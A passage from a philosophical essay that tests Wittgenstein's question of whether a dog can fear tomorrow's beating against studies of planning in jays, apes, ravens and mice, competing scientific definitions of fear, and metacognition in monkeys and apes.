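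They therefore designed an experiment in which a jay that planned and a jay that compensated would do opposite things. Each bird visited three rooms in turn, one a day for nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. The room it visited on days one, four and seven had peanuts, then macadamia nuts, then peanuts. A bird that compensated for past shortages would hide macadamia nuts there, because it had found them there less often. If the bird planned, it would expect the pattern to bring macadamia nuts to that room on day ten, and would hide peanuts.

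As a group, the six Eurasian jays that completed the test showed neither planning nor compensation. Of the thirteen models the researchers compared, the best explanation was that each bird had a favourite food and didn't care which room it stored it in. This model received a probability of 99.7 per cent, while planning received 0.14 per cent, mostly because of a single bird called Lisbon. A second experiment, with food on some days and none on others, was supposed to be easier. Six birds took that test, and the rooms again made no clear difference, although compensation was more probable than planning (16 per cent against 0.2).

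Amodio's results don't show that Raby's jays weren't planning. Amodio's birds belonged to a different species, spent only fifteen minutes in a room each morning instead of two hours, and had to follow two overlapping cycles. Wild jays probably never encounter an oak that has acorns only every other day. Each bird was tested only once, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Amodio and colleagues, including Clayton, call for both studies to be repeated. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* notes that a version of Raby's experiment with Canada jays did not produce her result, but they are also a different species from Raby's birds.

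Amodio's task was harder than Raby's, but it was the right one for Wittgenstein's question because a jay had to tell tomorrow morning from the morning after. In Raby's experiment the rooms never changed, so a jay only had to know that one of them had no food in it in the mornings. Amodio's team made separate predictions for a jay that provided only for the next day and for one that looked three days ahead. A bird that hid peanuts in one room for tomorrow and macadamia nuts in another for the day after would have been a fairly clear case of what Wittgenstein couldn't find in the dog, but none of the jays clearly did this.

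Another result suggests that storing food is a poor test of whether an animal has a sense of the date. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that the birds hid about the same amount of food whether they would get it back after one, 25 or 49 hours. They may have liked all three delays equally, or they may have had, in the paper's words, "no representation of delays at all".

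### Apes with tools and somewhere to go

De Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) found that scrub-jays with no choice of where to hide their food kept hiding it even though this never brought them a reward. Jays will also hide stones when they have nothing better to hide. Evidence of planning would therefore be stronger if it came from an animal without this urge, and from behaviour that didn't evolve to meet future needs.

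Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans chose a suitable tool, took it away and kept it for up to fourteen hours, including overnight, before using it. A tool isn't food, so an ape that keeps one overnight gets nothing from it until morning. In another experiment, chimpanzees and orangutans chose the right tool for a reward they could get an hour later.

Some evidence suggests that apes keep tools because they expect to need them. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, studied an orangutan who had begun, without training, to hang up the tool he used to rake in food. He did this mostly when he could expect to need it again, and rarely when he couldn't, though the expected need was only a short time away. In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, a more recent study of captive bonobos in a fairly natural setting, some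 animals arrived at a feeding device already carrying tools or the materials for making them.

Apes prepare for more than food. Santino, a zoo chimpanzee, collected stones and bits of concrete before opening time and later threw them at visitors. He hid some of them. Mathias Osvath, who described the case, holds that behaviour shows planning for a future state only if the animal's state of mind while it plans differs from its state of mind when the time comes. *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* quotes his view that Santino clearly meets this condition. Santino gathered the stones when there was nobody to throw them at. But visitors come to a zoo every day, so this doesn't show that he had a particular day in mind.

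The closest case to an announcement about tomorrow comes from wild orangutans. Adult males with fully grown cheek flanges give loud calls that last over a minute on average and carry for more than a kilometre, and they face one way throughout each call. In the swamp forest of Suaq Balimbing in Sumatra, researchers followed fifteen such males on 320 days and recorded which way they faced when they called and where they went afterwards. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) compared the two directions in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction One Day*. If the directions were unrelated, the angle between them would average 90 degrees.

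For 41 spontaneous calls that males gave just before going to sleep, the angle was typically between 50 and 70 degrees for most of the following day. The evening call predicted the male's direction better than chance until four in the afternoon, about 22 hours later. The prediction was far from exact, but it held even for calls that pointed away from the direction he had been travelling before bed. In the morning the males often made a detour, probably to eat, and then returned to the direction they had announced. If a male called again during the day, the new call predicted his route better than the old one did, as one would expect if he had changed his mind.

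Other orangutans seemed to use the calls. Females who had heard one in the evening tended to set off towards it the next morning, while other males had usually moved further away by ten o'clock. These two patterns are based on thirteen and seven cases respectively, and a single dominant male gave 30 of the 41 evening calls. Van Schaik and colleagues admit that a field study can't identify the mechanism behind the males' behaviour. But they argue that it can't just be a memory cued by the place where the male called, because he doesn't go back there after his detour.

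Male orangutans call in the evening in the direction they will travel the next day. If a cat stalking a bird is the natural expression of an intention, this call looks like the natural expression of an intention for tomorrow. It is less clear that the call indicates when the male will go. Males also call during the day in the direction they are about to take, and nobody has found a difference between the calls that would mean "tomorrow" rather than "now". An evening call is about tomorrow because the male sleeps before he travels. He may keep a goal through the night without any thought about the date, as a person may fall asleep on a train to Vienna and still be going to Vienna in the morning.

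### When it could go either way

People who fear a beating tomorrow usually think it might not happen. If they were certain it would, they would be more likely to say they dreaded it or were resigned to it. So it would be useful to know whether animals can prepare for two outcomes when they don't know which will come. Suddendorf and his colleague Jonathan Redshaw doubt that apes can judge how certain their own memories are. If they can't, it would be hard for them to know when to prepare for more than one outcome.

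*Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. To get at insects in underground nests, chimpanzees need one stick to make a hole and another to fish with. Puncturing sticks from earlier visits may already be lying at the nest. Chimpanzees occasionally arrive with both tools, and sometimes with several fishing probes. They may bring these because they don't know what they will find there.

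The study offers this only as a possibility. A chimpanzee that just liked carrying both sticks would behave the same way on any one visit. We would learn more by checking whether chimpanzees bring the spare stick more often to nests they haven't visited for a long time, where their information is likely to be out of date. The study lists this among the things future researchers should measure.

### Ravens and the value of a stone

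Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, addressed the objection that jays might plan only when hiding food. They tested five ravens on two tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. In one, a bird learned to drop a stone down a tube to open a box containing a piece of dog food. In the other, it learned to trade a token to a human for food. The ravens then had to choose the stone or token from among other objects while the box or human was absent, and keep it until they could use it. They did this with delays of fifteen minutes and seventeen hours.

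Scientific American reports that the ravens also passed up a smaller piece of food in favour of the tool or the token, even when they couldn't use it for seventeen hours. National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) quotes an outside scientist who says this suggests that ravens may have a general planning ability that they can apply to new kinds of behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the raven may have come to value the stone itself, much as people come to value banknotes. During training, it repeatedly got dog food after dropping the stone in the tube. It would then pick the stone out of a tray because it likes it, and give up a small treat for it because it likes the treat less. When somebody produces the box seventeen hours later, the raven still has its stone and does what it has learned to do, without ever having thought about the next day. Redshaw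 and the psychologist Robert Hampton have both questioned the raven study, and Johan Lind has built a learning model that reproduces its results without any foresight.

Osvath had already recognized this difficulty in *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), which discusses an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees had extensive training with an object they could exchange for food. Osvath and Persson remark that researchers traditionally regarded such training as incompatible with a test of planning, because it leaves open that the animals have merely learned an association. Those chimpanzees failed to keep the object for a later exchange despite their training, although Osvath and Persson's own apes succeeded. The failure shows that learning to value an object doesn't guarantee that an animal will keep it, but it doesn't show that the ravens kept theirs for any reason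 beyond such learning.

Kabadayi and Osvath say that the ravens took into account how far off the later event was, which is harder to explain by a fondness for stones. If past rewards alone had settled how much a raven wanted the stone, the length of the wait should have made no difference, unless something in the situation had already taught the bird to expect a long one. So at least one creature without language may make choices that depend on how far off a future event is. Scrub-jays showed no sign of this when they were hiding food.

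### Keeping up with the world

The simpler explanations so far concern particular experiments. *Thinking in and about time* (Hoerl and McCormack, 2018) offers a general account of how an animal could manage so much without thinking about other times. It distinguishes two systems for dealing with change. The *temporal updating system* evolved first and develops earlier in children. The *temporal reasoning system* comes later in both evolution and childhood, and adult humans use both systems.

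Suppose a taxi firm keeps a map on the wall with a pin for each of its cars, and somebody moves a pin whenever a driver calls in. The map is useful, but it shows only where the cars are now, not where they were this morning or will be tonight. An animal with nothing but an updating system would be in roughly the same position. It would keep an accurate picture of its surroundings and revise it whenever something changed, but the picture would not include any other times. To think about tomorrow, the animal would need something more like a timetable, which represents events at different times.

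A surprising amount of the evidence is consistent with animals having only a map of how things are now. On this account, the jay that leaves the old worms alone has updated its map to show bad food on that side of the tray. Raby's jay has marked one room as a place without food, and puts food there. The orangutan's map includes a destination, and the raven's includes a stone worth keeping. This would also neatly answer Wittgenstein's "Why not?" A dog could take a raised hand to mean that he is in danger now, but he would have no way to represent tomorrow.

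We should be a little cautious about such a neat account, because a thought about the future is easy to redescribe as one about the present. "There will be no breakfast in this room tomorrow" becomes "this is a room without breakfast". We could do the same to many human thoughts. The redescription becomes awkward only when an animal treats a thing differently depending on when it is due. Even then, an egg timer can keep time for a single kind of event, so that ability alone would not show that the animal has tomorrow in view.

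*Problems with the dual-systems approach to temporal cognition* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2019), one of many replies, argues that people have a single system, which becomes able to represent time. If there are two systems, a species either has the second or lacks it, and Wittgenstein's line falls in a definite place. But if one system gradually acquires a new ability, some animals may have got part of the way, and a description like "he fears a beating tomorrow" might well be partly right about some of them.

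Researchers have also looked for better evidence that animals can recall past events. Zentall asks an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to remember. A person who always has pizza on Mondays can say on Tuesday what she ate last night without recalling the meal, but without such a rule she would have to think back.

In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. Later, the two lights appeared in the middle of a different task. The birds chose correctly over 66 per cent of the time, and over 80 per cent of the time when the task had just unexpectedly provided or withheld food, perhaps because surprises are easier to remember. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* describes a test on the same principle, in which jays used information they had picked up incidentally. These results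 make it harder to claim that animals remember nothing of the past. But the pigeons had to remember only whether they had eaten moments before, which is very different from expecting something the next day.

### A jay's breakfast and a dog's beating

None of the animals in these experiments was a dog, and nobody should run the experiment that would settle the matter, but we can describe it. Suppose a dog spends some nights in the kitchen and others in the shed. His master beats him whenever he wakes up in the shed, but nothing happens to him in the kitchen. After six days, the master leaves both doors open in the evening and watches where the dog goes.

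The dog's situation largely matches that of the jays in Raby's experiment. In the evening he isn't in pain, the master has not yet raised his hand, and the dog has had no reward on earlier evenings for making the right choice. If the dog did something that made sense only because of what happens in the shed in the morning, we would have roughly the same evidence about him as we have about the jays.

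The obvious thing for the dog to do is to stay out of the shed, but this would tell us very little. A dog who has been beaten three times in a shed will fear the shed itself, and he needn't think about the morning at all. The same worry led Raby to run her second experiment, but it is much more serious with a threat than with food. The dog's dislike of the shed would fully explain why he avoids it. A simple dislike of the hungry room can't explain what the jay did, because it went in and left food there when dislike would have given it some reason to keep away.

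We could borrow Raby's remedy and make both places unpleasant in different ways. Say that mornings in the shed bring a beating, and mornings in the kitchen bring hours without water. Avoiding one place would then not spare the dog an unpleasant morning. A dog with the knowledge of beatings that von Savigny describes would eat little before a night in the shed and drink a lot before a night in the kitchen. As with the jays, each place would need its own preparation, and what the dog did in the evening would fit the particular trouble that came in the morning.

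Even this dog would not quite fear that his master will beat him *tomorrow*. Mornings in the shed are always the same, so the most we could say is that he expects a beating when he wakes up there. "Tomorrow" in Wittgenstein's sentence picks out a single day. The master may never have beaten him on a morning before and may never do it again. To show a fear like that, the dog would need a sign of how long he had before the beating. If the master left the stick on the table when the beating was due the next day, and on the shelf when it was due the day after, we could see whether the dog fasted that night or waited until the next. Amodio's jays failed a similar part of their test, which used peanuts and macadamia nuts.

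The evidence weakens one support of the assumption behind §650 more than the other. It is no longer safe to say that creatures without language act only for their present needs. Present needs alone can't easily explain why apes keep a tool overnight or why Raby's jays store food as they do, although a habit of spreading food around explains the jays as well as foresight does. But the experiments provide much less evidence that any of these animals distinguishes one future day from the next. Wittgenstein had no experiments to go on when he chose his example, but it has held up rather well on this narrower point.

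Fearing tomorrow's beating also differs from storing tomorrow's food in what the animal must feel now. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is about needs an animal doesn't feel yet, and the best evidence against it is an animal that provides for tomorrow's hunger while it is full. A jay can do this without feeling anything about breakfast. Wittgenstein's dog is supposed to be afraid tonight, so he must already feel something. If he calmly refused his dinner, curled up and slept soundly, we might agree that he was preparing for tomorrow's beating but still hesitate to say that he feared it.

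## Whether fear itself depends on concepts

We need to know what fear is, and whether a creature needs concepts to feel it, to say what is missing in a dog that prepares calmly for tomorrow's beating. Wittgenstein (1967) approaches this question in *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of cuttings from his typescripts, by asking why a dog can feel fear but not remorse, and whether it would be right to answer "Because he can't talk" (§518).

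He doesn't answer directly. He next says that only someone who can think about the past can feel remorse, but adds that this is not a finding about which creatures happen to be capable of it (§519). He then says it is unsurprising that some concepts apply only to a being that has, for example, a language (§520).

A dog's inability to talk doesn't explain why he can't feel remorse in the way that his lack of hands explains why he can't tie knots. Suppose a drug gave a dog exactly the sinking feeling that people have when they regret something. He still wouldn't feel remorse, because remorse is about something one has done, and his feeling wouldn't be about anything.

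The answer is better as a remark about the concept, but it leaves out a premise. Remorse requires thinking about the past, and language matters only if such thinking requires it. Bennett argued in 1964 that it does, but eventually called his argument a hunch. Wittgenstein gives no argument for this claim in these remarks.

Hausen (2009), in *Wittgenstein's Investigations and Damasio's Explanations*, fills the gap by pointing out that remorseful people say they are sorry, or that they will make up for what they did. A dog takes no part in such exchanges. Fear is different, because our use of the word grows out of things creatures do without language, such as running away from a larger dog. But people can also show remorse without speaking, as when a man who broke his neighbour's fence in the night goes back and mends it before anyone is up.

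Suppose a dog bites the cat and the next day, with nobody watching, leaves her half his dinner, which he has never done before. We might call this remorse. A sceptic would say that he was trying to avoid further conflict, and it would be hard to prove the sceptic wrong, since almost anything a creature does to make amends will also improve its future. Attributing fear doesn't raise this difficulty, because we expect a frightened creature to try to avoid future harm.

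### The guilty look

Many owners who come home to find the dinner gone and the dog slinking away with his head down conclude that he knows what he did and feels remorse. Alexandra Horowitz tested this idea with fourteen dogs in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009). The owners forbade their dogs to take a piece of food and left the room. Then either the dog ate the food or the experimenter removed it. When the owners came back, some scolded their dogs and others greeted them warmly. The dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the food.

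Julie Hecht later studied the same look with two colleagues. She reports that owners could not tell from their dog's behaviour alone whether it had eaten while they were away.

In §492 of *Zettel*, Wittgenstein says that we can describe the behaviour of sadness or pain only together with its occasion. A child may cry from pain when she falls over and from sadness when her mother leaves. Horowitz found that the occasion for a dog's guilty look is the scolding, not the misdeed. This makes the look better evidence of fear, or of an attempt to placate somebody angry, than of remorse. Dogs may still feel remorse, but the look their owners rely on is a poor sign of it.

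Even if the dogs had looked guilty only when they had eaten the food, that wouldn't have established remorse. A dog who had learned that trouble follows when food is missing and his owner returns would behave the same way, because he was afraid of what was about to happen, not sorry about what he had done. That result would still have been interesting, because the dog would have feared a scolding before his owner gave any sign of one, as von Savigny's dog does after wrecking the roses.

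### Fear, anxiety and fearing that something will happen

Wittgenstein distinguishes what an emotion is about, its object, from what causes it (§488). If a man has had too much coffee and is afraid of the dark stairs, the coffee may cause his fear, but the stairs are its object. Wittgenstein suggests we could call anxiety undirected fear, because an anxious person behaves much like a frightened one but is not afraid of anything in particular (§489).

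Psychologists often distinguish fear from anxiety differently. According to *The ecology of human fear*, some use "fear" when a threat is tangible and imminent, and "anxiety" when it is abstract or remote in space or time. A man who knows he will be beaten at noon tomorrow is anxious by this standard, but he is afraid by Wittgenstein's because his state has an object.

The difference matters when we read that animals feel anxiety. Research on rodents separates potential threats from distant and close ones. But a rat that is wary of a potential threat need not be thinking about the future. It may be wary because a cat could be nearby *now*. So we can't infer from a rat's anxiety that it is thinking about tomorrow, even though people tend to be anxious about the future.

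Fearing *that* something will happen is different again, because the "that" clause specifies what would make the fear come true. It may involve little or no feeling, as when someone says "I'm afraid that the shop will be shut." Wittgenstein also distinguishes acute fear from fearing somebody "chronically" (§492), as one may fear a violent neighbour for years without constant alarm. A person's fear of a beating tomorrow resembles both. He may forget it over dinner, then feel it again when he goes to bed and thinks about the morning.

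Fearing tomorrow may be harder for a dog than preparing for it, perhaps because fear needs a trigger. A raised hand makes him fear a beating now. When there is no hand or stick to see, something else must trigger the fear, and in people it is usually a thought. Preparation doesn't require fear, so it doesn't require that trigger.

Wittgenstein also notices in §501 that giving someone reasons can remove a fear, though not a toothache. If she says she can't think of something without fear, we may explain why there is no reason to be afraid. We can't give a dog reasons in words, but if we put the stick back in the cupboard and show him our empty hands, he will probably calm down. So his fear depends on how things seem to him, which doesn't require words. But nothing we could show an ordinary dog would reassure him about tomorrow while leaving him afraid of today.

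### Mice that know when to be careful

Animals can, however, learn that a place is dangerous only at certain times of day. *Circadian Time-Place Learning in Mice Depends on Cry Genes* (van der Zee, Havekes and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with hungry mice and mild electric shocks, and *Circadian clocks and memory* (Mulder, Gerkema and Van der Zee, 2013) describes how it worked. The maze had three arms, each with food at the end, beyond a metal grid. The mice entered it three times a day, for example at nine, noon and three. A mouse that stepped onto the grid got a shock in the left arm at nine, in the middle arm at noon and in the right arm at three.

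The researchers counted a session as correct if the mouse visited both safe arms first and then either avoided the dangerous one or left it until last. A mouse that chose at random would do this a third of the time. After five days, the mice got about 80 per cent of their sessions right.

The mice could have done this without any sense of the hour, by learning a fixed order of arms to avoid. The researchers therefore skipped some sessions, so that a mouse following the order would avoid the wrong arm, but the mice did as well as before. They also succeeded under constant light, so they weren't timing how long it had been since the lights came on. Mice without *Cry1* and *Cry2*, two genes that the body's internal clock needs, never did better than chance. Those mice could still learn to avoid a shock and to find food in a particular place, so their difficulty was with the time of day.

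A mouse may fear a shock when it is nine o'clock without its fear being about nine o'clock. Von Savigny's point about "now" applies here: the time at which a fear occurs is distinct from the time it is about. A driver who is nervous at a level crossing only when the lights are flashing is afraid of the train, not the flashing. Similarly, the hour may prompt the mouse to be careful in the left arm without being part of what it expects there.

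Experiments with a single dangerous place show this pattern even more clearly. In *Circadian modulation of performance on an aversion-based place learning task in hamsters*, golden hamsters learned at a fixed time of day that one place brought shocks and another was safe. They strongly avoided the dangerous place 24 and 48 hours after their last training, but not at all at 32 and 40 hours. In *Implicit time-place conditioning alters Per2 mRNA expression selectively in striatum*, Shrestha, Šuchmanová and colleagues (2018) trained mice at one of two times of day, eight hours apart. The mice avoided the place only when tested at the time of day they had been trained.

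At 40 hours, the hamster would have walked in whether it had no fear of the place or knew that the place would be safe for another eight hours. Mulder and colleagues mention a third possibility for such results, that the shock has set a daily rhythm in the animal's tendency to freeze, much as daylight sets the rhythm of its sleep. They don't think this can explain the results from the three-armed maze, where the mice must have learned which place goes with which time.

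The psychologist Charles Gallistel has proposed that animals automatically record what happened, where and when. If he is right, the time of day may well be part of what the mouse *remembers*. Mulder and colleagues also discuss the proposal that animals link all three only when mistakes have serious consequences. In one experiment, well-fed rats failed to learn that an underwater platform was in one place in the morning and another in the afternoon. Other rats learned to use the time of day in such a task when the researchers made them swim in weighted belts. A beating is a serious consequence too, so a dog whose master beats him every evening at six might easily learn the hour.

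If this dog starts hiding at half past five, his fear comes before the beating and before any sign of his master. But half past five could warn him of a close danger just as the raised hand warns other dogs, only half an hour ahead instead of a second. Nothing he does distinguishes a beating this evening from one tomorrow evening.

To show that an animal fears something later in the day, we would need to see it do something at one hour that made sense only because of another, as with the rats and their midday chocolate. The middle arm was safe at nine o'clock but not at noon. A mouse that carried off the food from the middle arm at nine, and only on days when it would be back at noon, would go some way towards showing such a fear. The mice in the experiment showed only that they knew which arm to avoid while they were in the maze. So the experiment is evidence of fear felt at a particular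 time, not fear of a later one, if it is evidence of fear at all. By the fifth day the mice may have been avoiding the arm as calmly as a person steps round a puddle.

### What scientists mean by fear

Whether the mice were afraid depends partly on what we call fear, and scientists who study fear have never agreed on that. *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* describes two traditions. Darwin treated fear as a state of mind that we inherit from other mammals through our nervous system. The behaviourists, who dominated psychology for several decades from the 1920s, distrusted explanations based on conscious states but kept using the word "fear". They used it to mean something that connects a threat with an animal's response, usually without implying that the animal felt anything.

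The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent much of his career studying how rats learn to react to a sound that comes before a shock. This learning depends on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. He called the amygdala and its connections a "fear system". According to *Understanding Emotions*, he now thinks this was a mistake, because "fear" should refer only to the conscious feeling. He explains in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that the amygdala controls defensive behaviour without consciousness, whereas the feeling of fear comes from circuits involved in cognition in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

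His main evidence comes from people. When researchers show someone a threatening picture too briefly for her to notice it, her amygdala responds and her body reacts, but she reports no fear. In later studies, healthy people still reported no feeling even when pressed. Threats have similar effects on people with *blindsight*, who have lost conscious vision in part of their visual field through brain damage but can still respond to some of what is there.

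*Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* quotes LeDoux's conclusion that we should not use subjective fear to describe defensive behaviour in species where "such states cannot be verified by verbal report". He would have us say instead that the rat shows a threat-elicited defence response. He would count a person's saying that she is afraid as evidence of fear, but not a dog's hiding under a chair.

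Michael Fanselow, an American psychologist who also studies defensive behaviour in rats, rejects this restriction. He describes fear as "the activation of the defensive behavioral system". It produces bodily changes, movements such as freezing or running, and thoughts and feelings, which are one component among others. Fanselow can therefore find out whether a rat is afraid by examining how it responds to threats, without needing a verbal report.

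*Tonic immobility* shows what difference this makes. Some animals go rigid when a predator seizes them, and one hypothesis is that they do so out of fear. If Fanselow is right, we can test that hypothesis by seeing whether other threats make the immobility last longer. But if LeDoux is right, the hypothesis doesn't make sense for a hen or a lizard, because we can't verify that the animal is afraid.

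The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp agreed with Fanselow that animals have fear but was more interested in what they feel. When he stimulated regions deep beneath the cortex, animals froze or fled, and afterwards avoided the places where it had happened. People report terror when surgeons stimulate similar regions. Panksepp concluded that the feeling of fear arises in these regions, and that rats have it too. He would count an animal's efforts to escape or prevent a state as evidence that the state feels bad.

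The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives concepts a much larger role. She holds that we construct emotions by using concepts to make sense of what is happening in and around our bodies. A racing heart can accompany fear, excitement or exercise, and she thinks no pattern in the body or brain occurs in every case of fear and only in fear. If she is right, a creature without a concept of fear could feel agitated and miserable but not afraid. To persuade her that an animal feels fear, one would have to find such a pattern in both animals and people, or show that the animal has the concept.

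Barrett's position resembles Davidson's claim that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, and small children are a problem for both. An eighteen-month-old who screams and clings to her father when a large dog comes in doesn't seem to need the concept of fear to be afraid. Barrett could say that the child is only distressed, or that she already has a simple form of the concept, but a dog owner might want to say the same about their dog.

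LeDoux's position is also close to lingualism in its implications for Wittgenstein's dog, but for different reasons. Davidson denies that any feeling the dog has is *about* a beating. LeDoux doubts that we are entitled to say the dog feels anything, though he could allow that the dog's brain registers the coming blow and prepares him for it.

### How much of this is about the word

In 2019 the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs brought LeDoux, Fanselow, Barrett and others together in print to discuss how to define fear, and they didn't settle on a definition. They may have disagreed about something that more recordings can't resolve. LeDoux and Fanselow can watch the same rat freeze, record the same activity in its amygdala and agree about what it will do next, but they could still disagree about whether to call its state fear.

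Wittgenstein foresaw something like LeDoux's vocabulary. In §524 he imagines a concept of fear that applies only to animals, and only on the basis of observation. The verb would have no first person, so nobody could use it to express their own fear. He thinks such a concept might be quite useful. Hausen takes this to show that the fear we ascribe to animals already falls under a slightly different concept from our own. But Wittgenstein says only that there *could* be such a concept, which suggests that it isn't the one we have. We say that the dog and the postman were both afraid, and we don't feel that the word means something different for each.

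LeDoux's rule about verbal report also depends on a doubtful picture of such reports, in which a frightened person looks inward, observes fear and then announces the result. If what Wittgenstein suggests about "it hurts" also holds for "I'm afraid", her words are instead one expression of fear among others, and it would be odd to trust them while giving the other expressions no weight.

The experiments with unnoticed pictures don't remove this difficulty. They show that some parts of fear, such as a response in the amygdala, can occur without the rest. But a woman whose palms sweat slightly at a picture she hasn't noticed isn't behaving like a frightened person, so Wittgenstein would have no reason to call her afraid either. The dog under the chair shows much more of the behaviour of fear. LeDoux can still insist that all of this behaviour might occur without any feeling. That is possible,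 but he would need evidence from people who fled, hid and trembled, yet sincerely said they had felt nothing.

Part of the dispute is factual. Panksepp held that feelings of fear arise from circuits beneath the cortex, while LeDoux thinks that they need the cortex, and they can't both be right about people. Barrett's claim that no single pattern is common to all fear is also empirical. The answers matter in practice, because a drug that stops rats from freezing will comfort a frightened patient only if it also affects whatever produces her feeling. *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* stresses how much this distinction between behavior and feeling matters for applying animal research to people. The same study describes the feeling as "ultimately inaccessible" in animals, so applying results about the human brain to the dog requires a further argument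 about how similar his brain is to ours.

LeDoux and Fanselow disagree about animals largely over how to use the word "fear", while LeDoux and Panksepp disagree mostly about facts. Barrett's position combines a prediction about brains with a proposal about what to count as fear. Fanselow's and Panksepp's use of the word fits ordinary usage, since people called dogs afraid long before anyone had heard of the amygdala. LeDoux is still entitled to recommend a stricter use in the laboratory, where the ordinary word may lead readers to assume a feeling that nobody has measured.

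Such a change wouldn't get rid of Wittgenstein's question. If we said that the dog shows a defence response to a beating, instead of saying that he is afraid his master will beat him, we would still find it natural to say this when his master has raised a hand to beat him, and strange to say it about a beating tomorrow.

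## Whether an animal can find out that it was wrong

Suppose the master raises his hand only to take his hat off its hook. The dog dives under the chair, sees the hat and comes out again. The dog was wrong about what was going to happen and is no longer afraid, but it isn't obvious that he has found out he was wrong. This mattered a great deal to Davidson, who held that no creature can have beliefs, or fear that something will happen, without grasping the difference between a true belief and a false one, and that only speakers can grasp it.

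This requirement is harder to meet on some readings than on others. On the weakest reading, a creature need only react when something it expected fails to happen. On a stricter reading, it must weigh new evidence against what it already took to be true. On the strictest, it must understand that a belief, its own or another's, can be false.

### The toy behind the screen

Davidson proposed surprise as a sign that a creature has the concept of belief, and psychologists can look for surprise in creatures that can't talk. Roskies describes an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-old infants watched one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They also looked longer at wrong answers to other small sums, including subtractions, so they don't simply like looking at a single toy. Monkeys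 tested the same way also look longer when their expectations fail.

These infants were more than a year away from talking. Davidson could say that they already have an immature capacity for language and that this is enough, but, as Roskies points out, the monkeys will never talk. So if looking longer requires the concept of belief, a creature can have that concept without language.

Carruthers's account of surprise allows a defender of Davidson to reply that a creature can detect a mismatch without recognising a mistake. Roskies suggests that the infant may only compare an image of two toys with what she sees, and trust her eyes over the image. A supermarket's self-service till compares weights in much the same way when it calls an assistant because the shopping in the bag is too light, and nobody thinks the till has any idea of having been wrong.

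It would be more impressive if the infant crawled behind the screen to look for the missing toy, because she would then be acting on the mismatch rather than just staring at it.

### Monkeys that turn down a test

Some animals act on the state of their own knowledge. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed monkeys a picture and later asked them to pick it out from among others. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys did worse as the wait between picture and test grew longer, and that they declined tests after long waits. But when they could decline, they did well on the tests they took, even after a long wait. A monkey that had merely learned to decline after long waits would not have done better on those tests, because which pictures it still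 remembered didn't depend on the length of the wait alone.

In another experiment, Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers. A monkey saw six pictures, then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it chose between a high bet, which gave a large reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and a low bet, which gave a small reward either way. The monkeys bet high more often when they had answered correctly.

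Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, tested monkeys' memory for the order of events, which Hampshire had thought it senseless to ascribe to an animal. The monkeys saw five images one after another and had to indicate which of two had come first. They made more mistakes, and were more likely to avoid the test, when the two images had appeared close together. So a monkey can remember the order of events, at least over the short period that working memory covers, and has some sense of when that memory is unreliable.

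In a later summary, Hampton (2019) cautiously calls monkeys "sometimes metacognitive", meaning that they sometimes monitor their own thinking. Only some of this monitoring seems to him to depend on introspection. For example, a monkey might hesitate before a hard test and learn that it does better by declining whenever it hesitates. It would then be responding to its own hesitation without thinking about its memory.

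Davidson's defender can answer more simply that a monkey that declines a test has forgotten the picture. It doesn't have a false belief about the picture, so it has no mistake to recognise. Someone who can't remember where they left their keys isn't mistaken either, unlike someone who is sure the keys are in the drawer and opens it to find them missing.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, came closer to the second case by letting the animal commit to a choice first. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which held food, and could then exchange its choice for a smaller but certain reward. It did so more often when it hadn't seen where the food went. Jones and Call found the same effect when the chimpanzees never saw the food being hidden and only the number of hiding places varied. This counts against Suddendorf and Redshaw's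 doubt that apes can judge how certain their own memories are. But the chimpanzees may not have thought of their guesses as possibly false, since they may just have valued a cup less when it was less likely to contain food.

### Looking again

O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, gave apes a reason to doubt a choice they had already made. Eighteen apes looked through the windows of two boxes, each holding a reward, and chose the box with the bigger one. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second view. On some trials, lenses in the windows made the bigger reward look smaller and the smaller one look bigger. Before making a final choice, the ape could peek into the boxes from above.

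The apes and the five-year-old children peeked more often when the two views conflicted than when they agreed, but the three-year-olds did not. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have objected that animals in such experiments may consider only one piece of evidence at a time. An ape that had forgotten the first view and was unsure about the second might also peek. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that when the views conflicted, the participants more often looked first into the box that the new view counted against. The new view was the same whether or not it conflicted with the old one, so the old one must still have influenced the participants. However, they report this result only for all participants together, not for the apes separately.

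In a second experiment, the conflict came from a partner. Seventeen apes saw a reward go into one box, then saw a partner choose the other box, where the partner had secretly been shown a reward. Three- and five-year-old children peeked more often after such a disagreement. The apes ignored it, although they had noticed their partners' choices, which they followed 63 per cent of the time when they had no information of their own.

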